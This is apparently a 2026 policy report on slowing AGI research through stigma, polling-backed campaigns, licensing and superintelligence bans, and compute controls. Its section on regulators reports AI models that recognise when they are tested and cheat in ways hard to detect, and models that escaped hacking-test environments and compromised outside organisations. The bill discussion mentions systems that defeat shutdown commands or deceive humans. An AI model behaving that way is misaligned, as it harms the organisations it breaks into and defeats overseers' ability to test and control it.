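A simple model shows why it may take a lot of stigma to stop a laboratory. Suppose *P* people can do frontier research and a laboratory needs *N* of them. If stigma deters a share *d* of the *P* people, *P*(1 − *d*) are still willing to work. The laboratory cannot fill its posts if this number is smaller than *N*, which happens when *d* exceeds 1 − *N*/*P*.

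If 10,000 people are capable of AGI research and a laboratory needs 2,000 of them, stigma must deter more than 80 per cent to leave it short of staff. If AI tools allow the laboratory to manage with 500, that share rises to 95 per cent. Training more researchers also raises the share. If 20,000 people are capable and the laboratory still needs 2,000, stigma must deter more than 90 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real researchers are not interchangeable. A laboratory might be unable to replace a few dozen specialists, and deterring only them could then do serious damage.

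In this model, stigma is more effective if the aim is to slow research. Ten thousand people could staff five laboratories of 2,000 each. Deterring 20 per cent of them would leave enough for four laboratories, and deterring half would leave enough for only two. But some of the remaining laboratories might move faster by hiring staff from those that closed, so total progress might not fall in proportion.

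Stigma would shrink the field slowly if it mainly discouraged newcomers. Suppose that a field of 10,000 researchers gained no new members and a tenth of those remaining left every year. It would take about 15 years for the number to fall below 2,000. If 30 per cent left every year, it would take between four and five years. Stigma that began shortly before AGI was feasible would therefore have to persuade existing researchers to leave.

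Stigma would probably drive out cautious researchers first, because those who already worry about the danger have more reason to leave than those who think it imaginary. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 researchers are cautious, and that stigma drives out 80 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of the others. The field then loses 3,100 people, or 31 per cent, which is far too few to stop a laboratory that needs 2,000. But the cautious share of the field falls from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent, so development continues with fewer people inside who would object to a reckless decision.

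This selection effect is a serious problem for a campaign that only partly succeeds. It matters less if the people who leave are central to capabilities research, if their departure persuades a government to act, or if cautious employees already had little influence.

### Whom to blame

Miller has argued for stigmatising everyone associated with building AGI or superintelligence. Some people who share his fears would condemn only those responsible for frontier development. They object that "associated" could include safety researchers, or even people inside the industry who are trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed when a critic raised this objection, and said he did not object to people developing self-driving cars or other narrow systems. He wished for better words to distinguish that part of the industry from the part building AGI.

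A narrow target has practical advantages. If the public condemns safety researchers as harshly as the people who train new models, safety researchers gain little by refusing capabilities work. Employees who want to report a problem are also more likely to trust outsiders who don't already regard them as villains. But a narrow target leaves out many of the suppliers and investors on whom Miller's argument depends. Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work, since a method that makes a model easier to control can make it more useful, and so easier to sell.

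The critics also disagreed with Miller about whether to target people or products. He preferred personal disapproval from people who know AI developers, because hundreds of millions of people could not suddenly give up their email service or operating system. One critic answered that far more people use the products than know a developer, and that many developers socialise mainly with others who share their views. The critic added that if most people really believed superintelligence would kill them, they would find it much easier to build and adopt alternative products. Campaigners could try both a boycott to reduce companies' revenue and ostracism to put pressure on their staff, but either would require much stronger feelings than most people have now.

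### Public opinion

Americans have wanted slower AI development for several years. In August 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. The institute commissioned another YouGov survey, of 1,118 people, the next month. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

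The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), an FLI press release. Seventy-three per cent supported robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development.

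FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said in the release that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5 per cent figure does not establish that, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to build superintelligence first under strict rules. The wording of the 64 per cent question also made agreement easy, since few people favour building something before it is safe. FLI used another format that favoured its position in February 2026, when it asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI.

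In polls from autumn 2026, public support for restricting AI depended heavily on the question asked. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposed AI pause and superintelligence ban. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, with majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in favour. A week later, CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted slower development but very few wanted to stop AI completely, largely because most thought the country had to compete with China.

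These results are compatible because a voter can want ordinary AI to continue while supporting a pause that ends once safety rules exist and a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built. Stigma against superintelligence might therefore have much more support than stigma against "AI", which would have little.

Disapproval is also weaker than stigma. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent of Americans said that AI was bad for society and one third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, but 50 per cent said that it was good for them personally. Few people who benefit from a product are likely to end a friendship with somebody who makes it. About two thirds opposed new data centres, and more opposed them in their own communities. This opposition is more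 practical than stigma, because local officials can refuse building permits even if nobody shuns AI engineers.

Young people are the most worried about AI, which might eventually affect recruitment because AI companies hire many of them. Sixty-five per cent of those under 30 told the same pollsters that AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older. In that survey, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. However, graduates with the skills AI companies need may not share the views of their generation.

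Many people also expect AI companies to succeed whatever the public wants. In its analysis of the 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority believed somebody would develop superhuman AI, and half expected developers to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. People who think the outcome is inevitable have less reason to quarrel with a relative or give up an investment over it. The polls are worded too differently to show whether opposition has grown since 2023, but majorities have favoured a slowdown for three years while developers have continued to train larger models.

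### The superintelligence statement and religious condemnation

On 22 October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. FLI organised the appeal, and Lord Hunt backs its call for a conditional ban.

An unusually varied group signed FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. If only one political camp condemns a technology, the other may come to support it simply for that reason. The statement's stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. People who disapprove in private often keep quiet until they know that others agree.

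The list of signatures grew quickly at first, then more slowly. It had more than 50,000 names when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it in autumn 2025. By late July 2026 it had 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Signing took a minute and did not commit anyone to refusing a job or selling shares.

Religious leaders have used more explicitly moral language. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the statement, called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", according to Hardin. Walter Kim, another evangelical signatory, warned against building superintelligence without morally informed limits. Paolo Benanti, who advises the papacy on AI, also signed. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals two days after his election in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.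 According to an Irish Times headline in September 2026, he called for new rules to "disarm" AI.

A church can repeat a moral judgement for decades in many countries, which an online campaign cannot easily do. But these leaders have mostly condemned a goal or called for limits. Moore wants developers to build powerful AI tools quickly to cure diseases, and Kim wants people to use AI to relieve suffering, so a believer could follow either and still work for an AI company.

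Miller has gone further than these leaders. In 2023 he said he was only predicting a backlash, but in September 2025, at a conference of American national conservatives, he urged populists to fight AI developers "as betrayers of our species" and called the developers apostates and traitors, according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. A critic of his approach warned that presenting AI as a project of the left could lead left-wing people to defend it. In the Associated Press poll, however, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast (about three quarters compared with about half).

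### Dissent inside the laboratories

Disapproval from within the field affects recruitment more than disapproval from outside it, and it became much more visible in 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

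Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at the two companies, so his departure removed somebody who was making models more capable. He also gave up money, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees had to stay for six before receiving any of their shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to win would lead it to do so later.

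Common Dreams mentions two other researchers who left during the same period. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz left after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Turner agreed with Coxon, but his work at DeepMind had been about preventing catastrophe, so his resignation fits the selection effect more neatly than Coxon's.

More employees protested without leaving. Some had issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The Irish Times, which interviewed a dozen employees at several companies, reported that some staff urged their executives after Coxon's resignation to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, wrote that AI had a greater than 10 per cent chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition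 of Concerned AI Staff to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She asked colleagues to consider leaving, but also to think about how to use their influence if they stayed.

Connor Leahy, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, told the newspaper that researchers had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. Public warnings by colleagues make it easier for others to speak, which may be the most important change. This does not show that working at a laboratory has become shameful. Coxon acted on his own fears, and nobody appears to have shunned him into leaving.

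The same caution applies to reports of strain among staff. Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, summarises a Financial Times report that several employees of the British government's AI testing institute, AISI, had taken sick leave because of stress. Some researchers elsewhere had resigned, citing moral fatigue and doubts about the safety of their work. Employees blamed heavy testing schedules and worry about the systems, neither of which is public disapproval. AISI also tests models that other organisations build, so losing experienced staff weakens oversight without slowing those developers.

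None of these accounts contains figures that would show a fall in recruitment or research output. If stigma affected recruitment, there would be fewer qualified applicants, more rejected job offers or higher pay for the same post. Measuring the effect would also require counting people who never applied. Some people who worry about extinction have probably avoided capabilities research for years, and no company's records would include them.

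Output is even harder to connect with stigma. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But both moves followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside computer systems, which gave executives other reasons for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give them a strong reason to keep growing. Dissent has so far had a clearer effect on politics. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon's concerns when he said he would introduce his bill, and politicians from both main parties called for intervention.

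### When condemnation becomes a threat

In November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after receiving information about a threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence. One incident cannot show how often condemnation leads to threats, or whether this man would have behaved differently without a campaign against AI.

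Miller opposes violence and argues that it almost always damages the activists' cause, because they lose their moral advantage. He wanted enough stigma to pause AI for a few decades, but not so much that anybody attacked researchers or executives. One of his supporters doubted that campaigners could control the amount of stigma so precisely. That doubt seems justified, because a message that reaches millions of people will reach a few who are unstable, and its author cannot control what they do.

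The danger is greater if campaigners single out individuals. Miller imagined landlords refusing to rent to AI researchers and private schools rejecting the researchers' children. Such campaigns spread information about where people live and who their relatives are, which an attacker could use. Threats would also give companies a good reason to hide staff names and building locations. This would hinder the citizen monitoring that Miller hopes for, and employees might be less willing to criticise their employers under their own names.

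### Changing the goal of the field

A much milder approach is to lower the prestige of AGI without condemning researchers. In the position paper *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) ask their own research community to give up AGI as its guiding aim. They argue that the idea is so contested that it prevents researchers from choosing good goals.

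"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" identifies six problems that talk of AGI makes worse. Such talk creates an illusion of consensus, because people use the same word for different things. It encourages bad science and presents the choice of goals as free of values. It contributes to a "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal for reasons other than its merit, and to "generality debt", which builds up when they pursue generality without deciding what it is for. It also makes it seem normal to exclude other disciplines and communities from choosing goals. The paper recommends setting more specific goals, pursuing a wider variety of approaches and including more kinds of people.

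This proposal could affect academic research even without near-universal support. If a funder or conference asked applicants what their system was for, a vague promise of progress towards AGI would carry less weight. Students could change topic without admitting they had done anything shameful, and cautious researchers would have no special reason to leave the field.

Stigma would have much less effect on a company that pays its own staff and buys its own chips. Such a company could stop using the term "AGI", describe the same model as a tool for programming or drug discovery, and train it at the same scale. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues set out to improve the goals of AI research, and a field with more specific goals might well produce capable systems faster. If, as they argue, researchers cannot agree on what AGI is, campaigners will struggle to say exactly which work is shameful, and legislators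 will struggle to say which work is illegal.

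## Licences and legal bans on advanced AI

A legislature can restrict AGI research by banning it outright or by requiring a licence. Under a licensing law, a developer who starts work without an authority's permission breaks the law even if the work harms nobody. With either approach, the legislature has to define the restricted work clearly enough that developers can follow the law and courts can apply it.

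### How a licence would work

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines its ban and pause with a system of licences detailed enough to illustrate the usual licensing steps.

The bill's licensing rule would apply once a project's training compute reached 10^25 operations, a threshold that The Standard reports the head of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Developers can estimate their compute before they start training. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the bill's threshold. An inspector could compare this estimate with the developer's hardware. For example, 50,000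 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about 52 days to train this model if each performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

Under the bill, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would also have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). A useful plan would state how much compute the developer would use, what abilities it expected the system to have, how it would protect the system from theft, and which test results would make it stop. Before release, the developer could present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

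Department officials would judge the application with advice from a board of experts. An earlier US bill, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, relies more on government testing. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme for the most powerful models, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025).

Sanders and Casar want the new department to monitor frontier systems throughout their life, including after approval, and to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating a shutdown command. This matters because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing it. If the law covered only public release, the company could keep using an unapproved model to develop the next one.

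Penalties have to be large enough to deter very rich companies. Hawley's bill sets fines of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That minimum is less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, which might accept the fine in order to develop advanced AI first. Sanders and Casar would instead dissolve offending companies and imprison individuals for up to 20 years. The Standard also mentions a ten-year ban from the AI industry.

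### What drug and nuclear regulators can measure

In the United States, drug licensing begins before human trials. The company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results with a plan for the trials, then waits 30 days while the agency decides whether to block them. Doctors test the drug on small groups, then on larger ones, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA approves the drug only if the results show that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Inspectors visit the factories, and the agency can withdraw approval if patients later suffer unexpected harm.

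Nuclear licensing depends more on engineering calculations. A company submits a safety analysis of its design and site to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can license construction and operation separately or together. Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and backup generator fails, then combine these rates to estimate how often an accident would damage the reactor core. The NRC's guideline is less than once in 10,000 years of operation for each reactor. The United States has about 95 reactors, so if each were exactly at that level, one would suffer core damage about once a century. NRC inspectors work full time at every plant.

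Both agencies can count outcomes and have long records of earlier failures. AI regulators can count some things too, such as how many hacking exercises a model completes. But researchers have no accepted way to calculate the probability that a model will escape human control, and they disagree on how low that probability should be.

Repeated testing gives only limited assurance that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator runs 3,000 independent tests and the model never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000, so the tests rule out only higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. An unknown risk below 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for a drug that treats a deadly disease, but a model with these test results that performed a million similar tasks a day could still misbehave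 nearly 1,000 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing and in ordinary use. Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, some AI models can often recognise that they are being tested. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) cites research by Britain's AISI suggesting that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

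Testing can cause harm. Mondaq also describes how OpenAI's models escaped from environments meant to measure their hacking skills and compromised Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then discovered that its own models had compromised three organisations during similar tests. A regulator that had no authority until a company applied to release a model would be too late to prevent such accidents. An AI licence would therefore have to cover risky tests, as the FDA's rules cover human trials.

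Licensing as slow as that for nuclear reactors would be a serious problem for AI companies. Southern Company applied in 2008 to build two reactors in Georgia and received its licence in 2012. This was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first approval for new reactors since 1978, although rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also explain the gap. An AI company that waited four years would be several generations of models behind its rivals. People who want to slow AI can take this as evidence that a licence can work much like a pause. But China has built more than 50 reactors while the US built very few, so a slow national regulator can restrain its own industry without restraining those of other countries.

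### Laws already in force or about to take effect

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that apply specifically to frontier models. All three mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose information.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Permission before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and of other models that the European Commission designates | Notify the Commission, test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | Not required |
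| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |

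The 9 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example would meet the European threshold but fall just below both American ones. Its provider would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model would reach it. Notification may come before training ends, but the provider doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later order the provider to withdraw the model from the European market, or fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

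California's penalties are much smaller, at up to $1 million per violation. Large developers there must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they do not need to pass an independent audit. None of the three laws lets an official block a training run in advance.

China comes closer to licensing the release of AI. Since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules do not apply to research that a company does not release.

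Existing laws could make licensing easier to introduce. They require companies to identify their largest models, write down their safety procedures and report accidents, and a licensing authority would need this information. To require permission instead of notification, governments would mostly need political agreement and a capable agency.

### From licensing proposals to bans

In 2023, licensing was one of the main proposals in the American debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft supported licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that ran them. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models, but Congress did not pass their plan.

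Hawley's 2025 bill followed from that work but focused on evaluation by the Department of Energy. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. By late 2026, the bills attracting the most attention were ones that would ban superintelligence.

Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. Both went to committees, and neither has become law. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could "either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said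 they would stop or pause development under certain conditions.

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill drafted by ControlAI. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, restrict the "precursors" that could contribute to it, and commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress much further, because it is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP without government sponsorship, and these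 rarely become law.

Burnham has since proposed four international safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks, independent assessment and public benefit, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them in November 2027. The safeguards do not include a licence or a ban.

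ControlAI has also drafted legislation for the United States. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, says the group has shared the draft with congressional offices of both parties. He rejects proposals that would only slow AI development, because he thinks reaching superintelligence more slowly would not reduce the danger. His draft would allow other AI development, including for defence. It would therefore affect fewer companies than the bill from Sanders and Casar, but would depend even more on a clear definition of superintelligence.

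### Defining what is illegal

These definitions are hard to apply to a model that becomes dangerous after training. Suppose a model shows no dangerous abilities when its training ends. Six months later, somebody fine-tunes it, connects it to new software tools or finds a better way to instruct it, and it can now take control of important computer systems. A workable law would have to determine when the model became illegal and who was responsible.

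On the day the bill was introduced in the Senate, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted its definition as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Under this definition, a model that lacks these abilities when training ends is legal, but it may become illegal if someone else later modifies it. An earlier summary from Sanders and Casar also included any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the prohibited abilities. That wording would make the model illegal from the start, but only if somebody could show that the modification was easy. Regulators could try many modifications, but failing to find a dangerous one would not prove that none existed.

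The bill would also ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". This ban might apply to the model sooner. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), these characteristics are ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call also mentions the ability to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions.

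This wording is very broad. The bill's sponsors stated in their press release that current models can automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. A court might interpret "automate" more narrowly, to mean doing all the research without people. Even then, the bill would still cover systems that "greatly accelerate" the research, which many programming assistants arguably do.

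The ban on possession could also turn the owner of a legal model into an offender when a stranger discovers a new technique. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an owner who had never heard of the technique would probably avoid these penalties, but one who read about it and kept using the model might not.

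Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can subvert or circumvent the authorities. This definition deals better with later changes to a model, since it applies whether the ability came from training, fine-tuning or new tools. But a developer cannot use it to decide whether to begin a training run, because nobody knows at that stage what the finished model will be able to do. It might also cover a specialised hacking system that could disable police communications but do little else.

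Miotti describes the target of a ban as autonomous systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". This is clear enough as a warning but would be a poor legal test, because an inspector could confirm a loss of control only after it had happened. Any earlier finding would depend on a prediction.

Hawley's bill assigns responsibility best. It counts anybody who "substantially modifies" a system as a developer, according to Congress.wiki, so the person who fine-tuned the model would have duties as well as the original company. Somebody who only wrote better instructions for it probably would not. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations unless Congress approves a different definition, according to Congress Docket. A model trained with less than that would stay below the threshold after modest fine-tuning, however dangerous it became.

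Supporters of a ban can reply that many laws contain vague terms. American competition law, for example, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts have spent more than a century deciding what that means. The comparison is weaker for criminal law, because US courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Courts would also have much less than a century to clarify a ban on advanced AI.

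Vagueness is less of a problem for a licensing scheme than for a criminal ban, because an official can examine a particular project, ask for more tests and decide before anybody has committed an offence. The statute could use a simple trigger such as compute to determine who must apply, and leave the harder judgement about danger to the agency. It would also need to require continued testing after training and allow the agency to suspend approval, otherwise it would miss models whose danger became clear only later. Compute alone misses some capable models, so the agency would also need the power to review systems below the threshold.

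### Capture and concentrated power

In a 2023 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against licensing AI. They thought licensing would not stop the spread of powerful models, because the cost of training a model with given abilities keeps falling and capable models are already available to download. They also thought it would concentrate the industry in a few companies, leaving many products dependent on the same few models, so that a single flaw could affect all of them. They preferred to strengthen the places where an attacker would do damage, for example by improving computer security.

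Falling costs are a strong argument against a permanent licence with a fixed threshold. They matter less if the aim is to delay the most advanced systems for a few years, because the newest models still cost far more than copies of older ones. Better computer security would help against criminals who misuse a model, but it is unlikely to be enough against the systems that supporters of a ban fear.

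The argument that licensing would concentrate the industry is harder to answer. If an application cost $20 million to prepare, it would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project but double the cost of a $20 million one. An established company might therefore welcome licensing as protection from competitors, which is why some critics were suspicious when Altman supported it in 2023. A wider danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This could happen easily in AI because the agency would need technical staff from a small industry and might depend on companies for information about their own models.

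High thresholds give small companies some protection, because only developers of very large models have to apply. An earlier Senate bill on extreme AI risks also stated that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", according to the text on GovInfo. That general statement would not prevent an agency from favouring large companies. It would help more if small applicants paid lower fees, companies could appeal against refusals, and former officials had to wait before joining the industry.

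Concentration also helps people who want restriction, because five companies are much easier to inspect than 500. But each of the five would have more money for lobbying, and a government that depended on them for military or economic strength might hesitate to revoke a licence.

### Free speech, relocation and weak agencies

A licence requirement in the United States could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are particularly suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a government licence to publish encryption software online. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed in 1999 that his source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the licensing rules before the court could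 reach a new decision.

An AI company could make a similar argument about its models. It seems stronger against a ban on publishing a model or a research method than against a limit on training. Running 50,000 chips for two months is a physical activity, and the government can often regulate an activity even if the rule has some effect on speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That was one trial judge's provisional view, so the question remains largely open. Britain has no equivalent obstacle, because its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

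Companies might also move abroad. A government can reduce the incentive by applying its rules to every model sold in its territory, as the European Union does. This deters companies that need American or European customers, but not a project that keeps its model secret or sells it elsewhere. Moving frontier development would require many chips and a great deal of electricity, and other governments could refuse to supply the chips. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, and Miotti wants a coalition of countries to use its influence over chip supplies. Neither plan would prevent relocation unless the most likely destinations cooperated.

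The agency may be the weakest part of the system. It would have to hire people who understood frontier models and could earn far more by building them. Sanders and Casar's pause depends on staffing the new department, so members of Congress who opposed the pause would prolong it if they refused to fund the department. A president who wanted the pause to end could quickly appoint officials who would write lenient rules and approve almost everything. The law's effect would therefore depend heavily on who controlled the government after it passed.

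An AI agency could be made somewhat more independent by copying US nuclear regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission originally both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After critics objected to this conflict of interest, Congress split the agency, and a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), began work in 1975. The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, so it depends less on general taxation. However, companies that pay for their own regulator might expect influence in return.

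### The position of the US administration

President Trump opposes mandatory licensing. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which directs federal agencies to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks some companies to let the government examine their frontier models for 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* quotes a clause stating that the testing programme does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

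Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, he delayed it because he disliked parts of it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. The episode suggests that the industry can prevent oversight as well as shape it. But the industry is not united, and by September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight than Trump would accept.

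At the United Nations in September, Trump said that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence". He had told officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, so his remarks were partly about AI in general. But he also described AI as a race with China and rejected international control of it. Vice President J.D. Vance has sounded more cautious. Miotti quotes him telling AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but Vance's remark did not change the policy on licensing.

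Bills that Congress has not passed expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which would make committee hearings and votes more likely. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

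Casar has suggested a narrower bill that might attract some Republicans. It would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Such a bill would avoid the question of when a machine surpasses humans at most tasks. But the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, according to Reason. Engineers already use AI to write code and run experiments, so Congress would have to decide how much of that work an AI system may do before its developers break the law.

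## Whether controlling a few large compute sites is enough

A legal compute threshold works only if officials can find the people who have enough chips to cross it. Chips are easier to control than any other input to AGI research, because inspectors can count them and only a few suppliers sell them by the tens of thousands.

If dangerous training needed very large sites, governments could restrict AGI research by monitoring a few dozen of them and leaving everyone else alone. Whether that would be enough depends mainly on the size of the smallest training run they need to prevent.

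### Who makes the chips and where they are

Nvidia designs most AI chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market for the advanced processors inside them, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process it uses for most of them. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow most of the world's AI chip production by visiting a handful of companies.

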